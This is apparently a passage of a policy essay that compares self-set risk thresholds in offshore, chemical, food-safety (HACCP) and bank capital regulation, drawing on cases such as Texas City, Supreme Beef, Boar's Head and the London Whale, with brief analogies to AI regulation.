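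British offshore operators, like British nuclear plants, must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Transportation Research Board explains that an operator may refuse a further reduction only if it can show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The relief valve in the example brings a benefit of $90,000 a year. If it cost $20,000 a year, the operator would have to install it even if the plant already met the company's own limit. If it cost $150,000 a year, the operator might still have to install it, because a cost above the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The law gives no figure for "grossly", so the operator and the regulator have to argue about it.

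This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, with a public duty added to the firm's own criteria. American regulators have mostly used weaker checks. Pipeline operators keep their safety plans on file, and inspectors may read them later. Offshore operators must have an outside audit within two years of starting their safety programme and every three years after that.

Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, class safety cases as rules about how to manage risk rather than rules that prescribe particular actions. Such rules need fewer exceptions, but they leave a company less certain about what it must do and give an official less guidance about what to approve. However, Hale and colleagues argue that companies given detailed instructions stop studying their own risks and wait for an inspector to tell them what to do.

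Regulators have responded to this trade-off in opposite ways. The Transportation Research Board reports that the British and Norwegian offshore regulators have kept their requirements general so that operators keep taking responsibility for safety. The American pipeline regulator has been making its requirements more detailed, because some operators performed poorly and its original rules were ambiguous.

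### Texas City and Richmond

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot issue rules or fines. It has described what can happen when a plant has the required documents but does not act on what it knows. One of its best-known investigations was of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack open to the air, and the vapour ignited. The board found that the unit's hazard analyses had not dealt adequately with overfilling, even though most earlier startups had produced high liquid levels in the tower. The same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, which BP had not investigated. In 2002, engineers had proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option.

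All 15 workers who died were in or near temporary trailers that stood too close to the unit. Industry guidance at the time let each company set its own risk criteria for where to put such buildings. After the explosion, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published separate guidance for trailers.

Regulatory oversight also failed. In 1992, OSHA cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe, but it withdrew the citation as part of a settlement, and the refinery never connected that stack to a flare.

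In August 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, who all escaped, and about 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. The board found that in the ten years before the accident, Chevron employees who understood this type of corrosion had made at least six recommendations to inspect the piping more thoroughly or use a better material. Chevron did not carry them out effectively. The unit's hazard analysis mentioned corrosion as a possible cause of a leak but did not examine this type of corrosion or test whether the safeguards against it would work.

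These cases weaken the argument that a firm should set its own threshold because it knows its systems best. People at both refineries knew about the danger, but this did not change what the companies did. Both companies could afford to pay for the harm. Still, the board investigates accidents, so its reports cannot show how often a hazard analysis led a plant to fix something before anyone was hurt.

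### Why accident records cannot settle the question

The EPA counted about 150 reported accidents a year at plants covered by its programme between 2004 and 2013, and about 100 a year between 2016 and 2020. But the number of covered plants also fell, and there was no comparable group of American plants without the rule. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes a study of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 facilities by Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania. Kleindorfer found that economic conditions and the surrounding community, as well as regulation, affected accident rates, so a change in either could explain part of the fall.

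British data on safety cases have the same weakness. Reported leaks of oil and gas from offshore installations have fallen since the 1990s, but so has production, which peaked in 1999.

Most reported accidents are also much smaller than the disasters the rules are mainly meant to prevent. Suppose an industry has one disaster every ten years on average, and a new rule cuts the rate to one every twenty. The chance of a decade without a disaster is then about 61%, compared with 37% without the rule. A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence that the rule works. A disaster is also weak evidence that it has failed, because there is a 39% chance of at least one in a decade even when the rule works.

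Regulators and politicians can draw the wrong conclusion from such records. The Transportation Research Board notes that many observers thought American offshore regulation was working well until April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. Weeks earlier, President Obama had said that new technology had made offshore drilling much safer. Regulators had encouraged operators to adopt safety management programmes since the mid-1990s and had proposed making them compulsory in 2006, but they did not finish the rule until six months after the explosion.

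Even with better records, it would be hard to tell how much difference a planning rule had made, because most companies had some kind of safety system before the rule required one. A drilling company based in Britain, for example, might already have had a programme that met the later American requirement, so the rule might have changed little there.

The committee concluded that claims about the merits of different types of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. It found that management-based rules appear to have reduced risk in some settings, but warned that the effect may be hard to sustain. Once a company has dealt with the easier problems, planning can become a paperwork exercise, which some people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping". One study of plans for hazardous chemicals found that some smaller firms moved chemicals off-site to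 get below the amount at which the rule applied, and stored some of them unsafely.

Near misses, such as the eight earlier releases at Texas City, may be more informative than disasters because there are more of them. The committee suggests that regulators and companies collect and study such incidents, but warns that they may not track the risk of a disaster closely enough to base a legal limit on them. A regulator would also depend on companies to report their near misses, and BP had not investigated its own.

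### Better evidence from toxic releases

Researchers can learn more from pollution, because plants release it every year and only some states required planning. In the 1990s, 14 states required manufacturers to plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants nationwide and compared changes at plants in those states with changes elsewhere. Plants that had to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash report an earlier version of the results, in which the difference compared with similar plants was nearly 60,000 pounds.

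This is much stronger evidence than a nationwide fall in accidents would be. A national recession or a new technology would affect plants in both groups of states, so it would not by itself explain the difference between them. The result is also striking because planning laws could be weak. The one in Massachusetts, for example, did not require plants to follow their plans.

But the states may also have differed in how much political pressure their plants faced. Coglianese and Nash trace the Massachusetts law to public alarm over a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in the town of Woburn. Environmental groups seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out many toxic chemicals, so industry negotiated the planning law instead. Plants in Massachusetts therefore had reason to reduce their releases even without the planning requirement, to keep the threat of a ban from returning. If other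 states adopted their planning laws under similar pressure, the comparison gives planning too much credit.

The effect may not have lasted, either. The Transportation Research Board cites Bennear's study among research suggesting that the benefits of required planning are hard to sustain.

The result also may not apply to disasters. A plant that finds a way to use less of a toxic chemical often saves money on buying and disposing of it, so it may need no further push to make the change. A barrier against a rare explosion usually costs money every year and may never be needed. In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the planning laws worked where carrying out the plan paid off for the firm, and preventing disasters often will not pay off.

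Research on voluntary management systems is mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of British facilities in which those with formal environmental management systems kept better records and trained their workers better, but had no fewer accidents than similar facilities without them. They also describe an American survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, in which managers whose customers required such systems reported greater reductions in spills and leaks than managers without them. The British finding deserves somewhat more weight on safety, because the American managers were judging their own performance. Coglianese and Nash conclude from research of this kind that management-based strategies can help, but are not reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection.

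### American rule changes since 2017

The EPA has repeatedly changed how much outside checking its programme requires. In January 2017, it adopted stricter rules on preventing accidents and informing the public. Many of these never took effect, according to Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), and the agency repealed or weakened much of the package in 2019. In 2024, it restored and expanded many of the provisions. The new version required outside audits after accidents and made some plants study safer technologies. Plants also had to disclose certain safety recommendations they had declined and explain why. Such a disclosure requirement might have drawn attention to the kind of advice Chevron failed to act on, although the 2024 version covered only some types of hazard.

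In February 2026, the EPA proposed to remove or modify many of these requirements, including the ones on audits, safer technologies and declined recommendations. It would keep the basic duties to analyse hazards and plan for them. The law firm Spencer Fane, in its August summary *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule before the end of the year.

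The agency's reasons are partly about evidence. Its proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), calls some requirements unnecessary burdens because no specific data show that they have reduced or would reduce accidental releases. It is fair to ask for a reason to think that a costly rule works. The National Academies committee agreed that good evidence is scarce, but it also explained why accident data can rarely show whether a rule prevents disasters. A regulator that insisted on such data would have trouble justifying almost any rule aimed at disasters, whether or not the rule left decisions to the firm.

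The EPA expects the changes to save companies about $240 million a year, according to the Office of Management and Budget. At that cost, the existing requirements would break even by preventing one $2.4 billion disaster every ten years, but ten years of accident records would not be enough to tell whether they had prevented one.

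## Food plants that set their own critical limits

Food plants should give better evidence than chemical plants about firms that write their own limits, because food poisoning happens every day and a laboratory can find bacteria in meat before anyone eats it, while a chemical plant may run for decades without a disaster. American meat regulation is also a useful comparison because a 1996 rule combined each plant's own plan with a contamination limit that the government chose. For a few years, the government claimed the power to close a plant that kept exceeding that limit.

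### One product, step by step

HACCP, the hazard-analysis system that food plants use, dates from the 1960s, when NASA asked the food company Pillsbury to make safe food for astronauts. *One HACCP, Two Approaches*, by Hyde, Hoflund and Pautz, lists seven steps. A plant that makes liverwurst might carry them out as follows.

The plant first lists the hazards. Raw pork liver can carry Salmonella, and another bacterium, *Listeria monocytogenes*, can get onto the sausage after cooking. The plant then picks the steps at which it can control a hazard, such as cooking, and sets a critical limit for each, say 71°C at the centre of the sausage. A worker monitors every batch with a temperature probe. If a batch reaches only 66°C, the plant cooks it again or throws it away, and finds out why the oven ran cool. A supervisor verifies that the system works, for example by checking the probes against an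 accurate thermometer. The plant keeps records of all this for inspectors.

The plant chooses the 71°C limit itself. It could instead cook at a lower temperature for longer, which also kills bacteria. But it must justify its choice to the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the US Department of Agriculture that inspects meat and poultry plants. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) for July describes two parts to this justification. The plant needs scientific or technical support, such as a published experiment, and it must show that it can get the same result in its own building. If the experiment used thin sausages and the plant makes thick ones, the centres may stay cooler than they did in the experiment.

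California's SB 53 does not ask AI developers for scientific support of this kind.

The meat plant's freedom also has limits. FSIS treats ready-to-eat meat as unfit for sale if it contains any *Listeria monocytogenes*, so the public limit for that hazard is zero. The plant can choose to meet that limit by treating the product after cooking to kill the bacteria, adding something that stops them growing, doing both, or relying on cleaning alone. How often FSIS takes samples depends on which option the plant picks.

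### The public number and the Supreme Beef case

The 1996 rule added a check on results for raw meat. FSIS set a Salmonella standard for each product based on the national rate of contamination, which for ground beef was 7.5% of samples. It tested ground beef in sets of 53 samples and allowed up to five positives per set. If a plant failed three sets in a row, FSIS would withdraw its inspectors, and a plant cannot legally sell meat without their stamp.

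The rule let each plant choose its own method, but a plant with a poor method would eventually fail the tests. The rule also protected plants from bad luck, since a plant with a true contamination rate of 7.5% would fail a single set of tests about 20% of the time but three in a row less than 1% of the time.

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998. According to the appeal court's opinion, *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001), the first set of tests then found Salmonella in 47% of samples. The second set found it in 20.8%, although the company's own tests on parallel samples found it in only 7.5%. When the company was about to fail a third set, it promised to meet the standard within 180 days but did not explain how. FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors in October 1999, and the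 company sued.

The company argued that the Salmonella had arrived in the beef trimmings it bought. In December 2001, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in its favour. The statute let the department act against meat prepared in insanitary conditions that might have "rendered" it harmful. The judges read that word to mean the harmful change had to happen inside the plant. The tests measured only the finished meat, so they could not distinguish contamination added by the plant from contamination already in the beef it bought. A plant could therefore pass or fail because of the beef it bought, regardless of its own hygiene.

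The department's case was harder because raw meat containing Salmonella is legal to sell, since ordinary cooking kills the bacteria. The department replied that a plant must match its controls to the meat it buys. That makes sense from the consumer's point of view, but the court did not find that the statute gave the department power to require it.

CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the ruling took away the department's authority to shut down plants for exceeding the Salmonella standard. The plants still had to write and follow plans. FSIS could still test their meat, investigate plants that did badly, and publish the results. In June 2026 it was still updating a public list of how each poultry plant rates against the current standards.

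An AI regulator could run into the same problem. If a statute lets it penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks, a court may well refuse to let it enforce a risk threshold that the regulator wrote.

### Contamination and illness after 1996

The share of whole chickens testing positive for Salmonella fell at first, from about 20% in government surveys before the rule to about 11% in government tests during its first years. This does not show that the plans worked, because plants had to start following their plans and meeting the Salmonella standard at the same time. FSIS also did not choose plants at random, and it retested those that had failed, so its yearly figures are only a rough guide to the national rate.

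The plans stayed compulsory while enforcement later changed, which helps separate the two effects. After the Supreme Beef ruling weakened the threat of closure, the contamination rate for whole chickens rose to about 16% in 2005. In 2006 FSIS announced a tougher testing programme and said it might publish results for individual plants. It began naming the weaker plants in 2008, when the rate was about 7%. For chicken, then, contamination followed the strength of the public check more closely than whether plants had a plan.

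Ground beef fits this pattern less well. Its contamination rate kept falling for several years after the ruling, even though the case was about ground beef. One likely reason is that beef plants faced another public limit. The department already banned the sale of ground beef containing *E. coli* O157:H7, a more dangerous bacterium, and many of the measures that reduce it also reduce Salmonella. Neither series has a proper comparison group, so I treat both as suggestive.

 

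Human illness has changed much less. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance network has recorded roughly 15 confirmed Salmonella infections per 100,000 people in most years since 1996. This is partly because people also catch Salmonella from eggs, vegetables and animals. If chicken caused a fifth of infections and processing plants halved those infections, the total would fall only from 15 to 13.5 per 100,000, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

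The tests also counted a chicken with a handful of Salmonella cells the same as one with many thousands, and a mild type the same as a virulent one. A plant could therefore improve its score without removing the contamination most likely to make people ill. Tests of an AI model's biological knowledge could mislead in the same way.

### The juice rule

The best evidence on illness comes from fruit juice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required juice companies to adopt HACCP after several outbreaks, including one in 1996 in which apple juice carried *E. coli* O157:H7 (FDA, 2001). The rule took effect between 2002 and 2004, depending on the size of the business (Vojdani, Beuchat and Tauxe, 2008, *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005*).

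Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used CDC data on outbreaks from 1998 to 2008. Their study, like Bennear's on toxic releases, used difference-in-differences, which compares changes with and without the rule. They found that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared favourably with its estimated cost.

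This is stronger evidence than a simple fall in outbreaks, but it does not isolate the effect of self-written limits. The juice rule also required companies to use a treatment of their choice that cut the most resistant dangerous germ likely to be in their juice by 99.999%, a figure set by the government. The study measures the effect of the whole rule, and most of that effect may have come from the government's requirement.

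### The charge that HACCP is paperwork

*Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, US Senate testimony from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, criticises the juice rule, arguing that the solution was pasteurisation, not HACCP. The FDA expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, which works out at about $45,000 to $50,000 for each illness that Minor and Parrett estimated it prevented. That would be a high cost for preventing an upset stomach, but *E. coli* O157:H7 can cause permanent kidney failure in children.

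The testimony's broader complaint is that HACCP was useful when companies chose it, but produced "massive amounts of paperwork" once the government required it. Its best example is seafood, where the main danger was raw oysters. A plant that sells oysters raw has no cooking step to kill the bacteria. Illnesses from oysters nearly doubled by 2011 despite the rule, and every other seafood company also had to write a plan.

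Small firms make a similar complaint. In 32 interviews with food safety professionals in Europe and the United States, Hyde and colleagues heard that small businesses resented producing so many documents for so little food. The European Union lets such businesses follow an approved guide instead of writing their own plan.

Coglianese gives the main reply, which is that inspectors before HACCP checked meat for contamination by poking and smelling it, and that too many plants make too many kinds of food for government inspection to be enough. The Mercatus testimony proposes that officials instead trace outbreaks and publish the causes, so that buyers and lawsuits could punish careless companies. That could work for large outbreaks, but victims can rarely trace an ordinary case of food poisoning to a plant.

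The critics have a stronger case where one known treatment removes the hazard, as with juice, and Coglianese and Lazer's own theory favours a uniform rule there. AI has no treatment as dependable as pasteurisation that a regulator could require. The oyster example is more worrying for AI because once anyone can download a model, the developer may have no later step at which it can control misuse, however good its plan is.

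### Boar's Head

In 2024, liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused an outbreak of *Listeria* infections. FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025) reports that 61 people in 19 states fell ill. Sixty were hospitalized and 10 died. The company recalled more than 7 million pounds of meat and closed the plant.

The plant had chosen to control Listeria by cleaning alone, with no treatment to kill the bacteria after cooking and nothing in the product to stop them growing. The review identifies inadequate sanitation as a notable contributing factor. Inspectors had found meat residue from the previous day on equipment, condensation dripping onto exposed food, and broken floors that could hold water. The review does not cite undercooking as a cause, so the plant could have met its critical limit for cooking in every batch and still sold contaminated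 liverwurst.

Inspectors knew about many of these problems. They recorded 69 breaches between August 2023 and August 2024, or more than one a week, according to the trade magazine Meat+Poultry. The plant had to restore sanitary conditions after each one, but the breaches kept recurring. Officials who assessed the plant in 2022 had listed several breaches and warned that they could affect food safety if the plant did not deal with them properly. They still concluded that "no follow up visit is necessary", as quoted in Marler's *Has FSIS been "asleep at the switch" since 2022?*.

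FSIS concluded that inspectors needed better training and tools to recognise when repeated breaches point to a failure of the whole system. State employees inspected the plant on the federal government's behalf, and FSIS promised to oversee such arrangements more closely. The department's inspector general also began investigating how the agency had handled the violations (Henderson, 2024, *Following Deadly Listeria Outbreak, USDA Launches Internal Investigation*).

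More testing might have helped, but it could still have missed the problem. When FSIS took 81 samples at the plant in July 2024, only one was positive, from a pallet jack that moved between the raw and ready-to-eat areas. All 20 food samples were negative, although Maryland officials found Listeria in an unopened package from a shop. If 1 package in 50 is contaminated, testing 20 packages will miss the contamination about two-thirds of the time.

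FSIS has since moved towards testing the plant as well as the product. In September 2026 it announced that inspectors nationwide would swab four surfaces whenever they took certain routine samples of ready-to-eat food, according to Food Safety Magazine's *USDA-FSIS to Roll Out Listeria Environmental Sampling Program Nationwide at RTE Facilities*. They will also test for harmless relatives of the dangerous Listeria species, because it could survive in the same places.

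### The Salmonella limits that FSIS withdrew

In August 2024, FSIS proposed to restore an enforceable public limit for raw poultry. The proposal would have banned the sale of chicken and some turkey products with certain levels and types of Salmonella. The limit was 10 colony-forming units (roughly 10 living cells) per gram, according to CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry*.

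This would have dealt with both weaknesses of the old standard. It took account of how much Salmonella was present and how dangerous it was. It also declared the contaminated meat itself unfit for sale, so FSIS would no longer have had to show that conditions in the plant had made the meat harmful. Plants would also have had to send the agency their own test results.

The National Chicken Council, an industry group, called the proposal unnecessary and warned that it would waste food and raise prices (Food Safety Magazine, *USDA Withdraws Proposed Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry*). FSIS received 7,089 comments, mostly from organised letter-writing campaigns, and withdrew the proposal in April 2025. Its official notice, *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025), says only that the comments raised important issues that needed more thought. The most disputed issues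 included the agency's legal authority, the science behind the limits, and the cost to small producers.

A public limit is hard to enforce if the regulator does not trust the test, and a narrower limit has run into this problem. In 2024, FSIS set a limit of one unit of Salmonella per gram for breaded stuffed chicken, which can look cooked when it is raw. By June 2026, USDA was saying that test methods it had once accepted gave too many false positives, especially at low levels of contamination, according to The Daily Intake's *Consumer Reports Requests USDA to Release Information Regarding Salmonella Testing*.

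That same month, FSIS invited poultry plants to join a pilot in which a plant can measure Salmonella throughout its process or add a validated control step to its HACCP plan. In return, FSIS can judge the plant on as little as 13 weeks of results instead of 52, and the plant can ask to do some of its own tests less often. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, objects in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* that the pilot measures Salmonella but "does not decide."

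The shorter period would reveal a sudden change sooner, but its results depend more on luck. With one sample a week, a plant with a true contamination rate of 10% has about a 25% chance of no positive samples over 13 weeks, compared with less than 1% over a year. A plant that does badly over either period gets a poor rating on the public list and may face closer inspection, but FSIS cannot close it because of the rating alone.

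## Banks that modelled their own risk

Bank supervisors have had two powers that American meat inspectors lack. They can refuse a bank's risk model before the bank uses it, and they can compare the model's estimates with the bank's trading losses every day. If outsiders can stop a firm from skewing its own measurements in any industry, they should be able to do so in banking.

### What the supervisor fixes and what the bank estimates

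A bank's *required capital* is the minimum amount of shareholders' money it must have to absorb losses on its loans and trades. Banks usually find capital more expensive than deposits, so they tend to want less of it than the public wants them to have.

For trading, the bank's own model estimates its *value at risk*, the loss it should exceed on only 1 day in 100, or two or three trading days a year. Supervisors chose the 1 in 100, and they wrote the formula that turns the estimate into required capital. (The capital formula uses a ten-day version of the figure, but supervisors test the model on single days.)

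For loans, the Basel II rules that took effect in 2007 let a bank estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within the next year. Under the standard formula, a German bank that lent €100 without collateral to a company with no credit rating needed €8 of capital, however safe the company was. With an approved model, the bank needed only about €5.20 if the company had a 0.38% chance of default, but could need more than €8 if the company was much riskier.

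In both cases, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable and what the bank must do about it, and the bank measures the risk. An AI regulator that set a threshold might also have to rely on the developer's measurements, so the record of these rules is evidence about public thresholds as well as private ones.

### When a low estimate pays

Under the 1996 market-risk rule, a bank's required capital is at least three times its own estimate of its value at risk. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out how this multiple rises when losses exceed the estimate too often. If this happens on four days or fewer in a year, the multiple does not rise. It rises to 3.4 at five days, 3.85 at nine, and a maximum of 4 at ten or more.

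Suppose a bank's true figure is $20 million. If it reports that figure honestly, it must hold $60 million in capital. If it reports $10 million, and supervisors catch it and apply the highest multiple as a penalty, it must hold only $40 million.

The penalty works much better against small understatements than large ones. If daily results follow a bell curve, a bank that reports about $17.7 million instead of $20 million will lose more than its estimate on about five days a year. Its multiple rises to 3.4, so it must hold $60 million of capital, the same as if it had reported honestly. If it reports $15 million, it will have about ten such days and a multiple of 4, so it must still hold $60 million. Below $15 million, the number of such days keeps rising but the multiple doesn't, so every further dollar of understatement saves the bank four dollars of capital.

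The calculation leaves out the supervisor's other powers, so a bank that halved its figure could face more than a larger multiple. If it reported $10 million, it would lose more than that on about 30 days a year. The committee said that ten such days should lead supervisors to investigate and make the bank start improving its model immediately. Supervisors can also forbid the bank to use the model. A bank with five to nine such days has to show that its model is sound to avoid the higher multiple.

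Moderate understatement is safer for the bank, because a year of data cannot reliably distinguish a good model from a poor one. The committee calculated that an accurate model has an 11% chance of producing five or more bad days. A model that covers losses on only 97% of days, instead of 99%, has a 78% chance of producing fewer than ten. The bank also gets its lower requirement immediately, while any penalty comes later and only if market movements reveal the error.

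*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) studied 19 American, Canadian and European banks and concluded that the penalties gave them only weak incentives to improve their models and encouraged them to understate risk. There was no such fixed penalty for loans.

### German banks' estimates of default

The most detailed evidence comes from Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks in the central bank's loan register adopted their own models for credit risk. They had to switch their loans in stages, because supervisors had to approve the model for each group of loans, and a bank could take up to five years to move them all. During that time, a bank's own estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some of its loans but not for others.

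Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this delay to compare different banks' estimates for the same company in the same year. When a company borrowed from two banks, one might have already moved its loan to the new system while the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default, so their estimates should have been similar. On average, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank that had moved its loan, where the estimate affected the bank's capital.

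The lower estimates were also less accurate. Between 2008 and 2012, banks predicted that 1.8% of the loans under the new system would default each year, and 2.6% did. For their loans still under the standard formula, they predicted 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. An earlier version of the study, *The limits of model-based regulation* (2016), estimated that banks underpredicted defaults under the new system by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The 2009 recession does not explain the underprediction, because the banks' estimates were too low in every year, including during the recovery.

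Understatement was greatest where it saved the most capital. The formula is steepest for very safe borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated chance of default reduces required capital by a lot. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans under the new system into four equal groups by the bank's estimate:

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the average estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using the bank's estimate | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
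|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Sorting loans by the estimate exaggerates this pattern somewhat, since the lowest group includes many estimates that are too low by chance. But banks with less capital, which had more to gain, also gave lower estimates than other banks for the same company in the same year. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% on the unsecured part of these loans.

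The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new system and 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained among loans to the same company. This evidence is weaker than the default rates, because the researchers had to work out the interest rates from repayment patterns and could do so for only a small share of the loans. But it fits what the Chicago Fed warned about trading models in 1996, that banks might keep one model for managing risk and build a second to minimise their capital.

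Behn and colleagues found the problem mostly in new loans, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. When existing loans moved to the new system, banks did not cut their estimates of default risk. Supervisors would probably have noticed such cuts. With a new loan, a loan officer can lower the estimate without changing the approved model. The model can include judgments about, for example, the quality of a company's managers, and the officer can leave out a bad impression.

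Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation. Suppose three banks put a company's chance of default at 0.7%, 1% and 1.3%, and the true chance is 1%. The most optimistic bank offers the cheapest loan and wins the business, so the register records 0.7%. The recorded estimates would therefore be too low even if every bank's model were unbiased. But an optimistic bank should win loans by charging less, and these banks charged more.

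### Trading losses and shared loans

Studies of other countries and other kinds of risk have found similar results. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined the value at risk that some of the largest American, European and Canadian banks reported between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's model is accurate, its losses should exceed its reported value at risk on an average of 0.63 days per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 such days over the whole period, but 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it. Their estimates were therefore cautious before the crisis, when little depended on them, and too low during it, when losses were large.

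A sudden crisis could cause that pattern without any strategic behaviour. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter and found that a bank whose capital had recently fallen by a typical amount (one standard deviation) had 1.17 more bad days in the next quarter. They also compared banks on either side of the five-day line. A bank with four bad days in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already attracted the supervisor's attention. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many bad days in the following quarter as banks just under it. Some of them may have had worse models, but Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at exactly the point where the penalty begins.

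American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each must report its own estimate of the chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 15 banks and more than 14,000 such loans. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default for the same borrower. The gap between banks with low and high capital could reach a percentage point, enough to let a bank hold the same loans with about a quarter less capital. Slides presenting the paper give a maximum reduction of 20%.

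Plosser and Santos found that the same bank's risk estimates moved with its capital over time, which makes it less likely that banks with little capital are simply bolder than their partners and honestly see less risk. They also found that the estimates of banks with little capital were a poorer guide to the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks priced loans using information they had left out of their reports.

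The American study, by Plosser and Santos, found more bias in the risk estimates for risky borrowers, while the German study, by Behn and colleagues, found more for safe ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the same capital formula. A small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital on a safe borrower, but a bank needs a bigger cut to save the same amount on a risky one. Since the formula can explain either pattern, the stronger evidence is that both studies found lower estimates at banks with less capital.

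Banks can also lower their reported risk by choosing among permitted methods, which a supervisor who checks only whether each method is allowed would not detect. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) reports that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative ways of calculating value at risk. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported less market risk but had more of it.

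### The model that JPMorgan changed

In January 2012, an investment unit of JPMorgan Chase exceeded its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row. One of its traders, Bruno Iksil, was known to other traders as the London Whale because of his large positions in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. On January 30 the unit got back under its limit without selling anything, by switching to a new model that immediately cut its value at risk by about half, according to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*.

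Naked Capitalism's *Senate "Whale" Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) recounts that JP Morgan should have obtained approval for its new risk model from its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but did not. Analysts inside the bank had concluded that the old model overstated the risk, and the new model's lower figure let the trading unit take on substantially riskier trades. The bank later found that it had not implemented the new model properly and went back to the old one. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

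The supervisor had some of the information it needed. The bank had sent it reports showing hundreds of breaches of its risk limits, but the supervisor's officials told the Senate they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they thought riskier, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*. One official agreed that the new measurements should have been a red flag.

The old model would not have predicted a $6.2 billion loss either. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that the old method put the unit's value at risk at $129 million. Value at risk estimates the loss on an ordinary bad day, and the unit lost its money over months. Parkinson pointed out in 1998 that a bank could pass every test of its daily estimates and still suffer severe losses from a more extreme move in prices. But the old model would have kept the unit over its limit, so someone would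 have had to decide openly whether to raise the limit or cut the positions.

This is a single case, and the bank had set the limit itself. It shows how a firm can relax its threshold by changing how it measures risk, while leaving the threshold unchanged on paper.

### The case for using banks' models anyway

Defenders of internal models begin with the flaws of the cruder rules that came before. If every company loan needs €8 of capital per €100, a bank earns more on its capital by lending to a shaky company at 9% than to a solid one at 4%. Such a rule therefore pushes banks towards the riskiest borrowers in each category. The Chicago Fed saw the same problem with a flat capital charge on shares, which would encourage banks to buy the more volatile ones.

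The German evidence partly supports this. After the reform, banks with their own models increased their lending most to the companies they rated safest, as regulators had intended. Their models for loans under the new system were also slightly better at identifying which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still underestimate everyone's risk, so the reform may have improved the choice of borrowers while leaving banks with too little capital to cover the loans. Behn and colleagues did not assess whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

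Defenders also argue that banks' estimates can differ for good reasons. One bank may lend to safer customers than another. Some banks estimate the chance of default over a whole business cycle and others over the coming year. A bank with few past defaults in its records has to rely more on judgment. In 2013 the Basel Committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' capital requirements for loans to real differences in the risk of their assets. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a bank with a lower total is cheating, but a much weaker one to studies that compare estimates for the same borrower at the same time.

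Parkinson called the multiple of three arbitrary and thought it probably too high for some portfolios, so a bank that understated its trading risk might still have had enough capital. But the multiple was too low for other portfolios, especially those that are hard to sell in a crisis, and banks holding those could understate their risk too.

### The floor under banks' estimates

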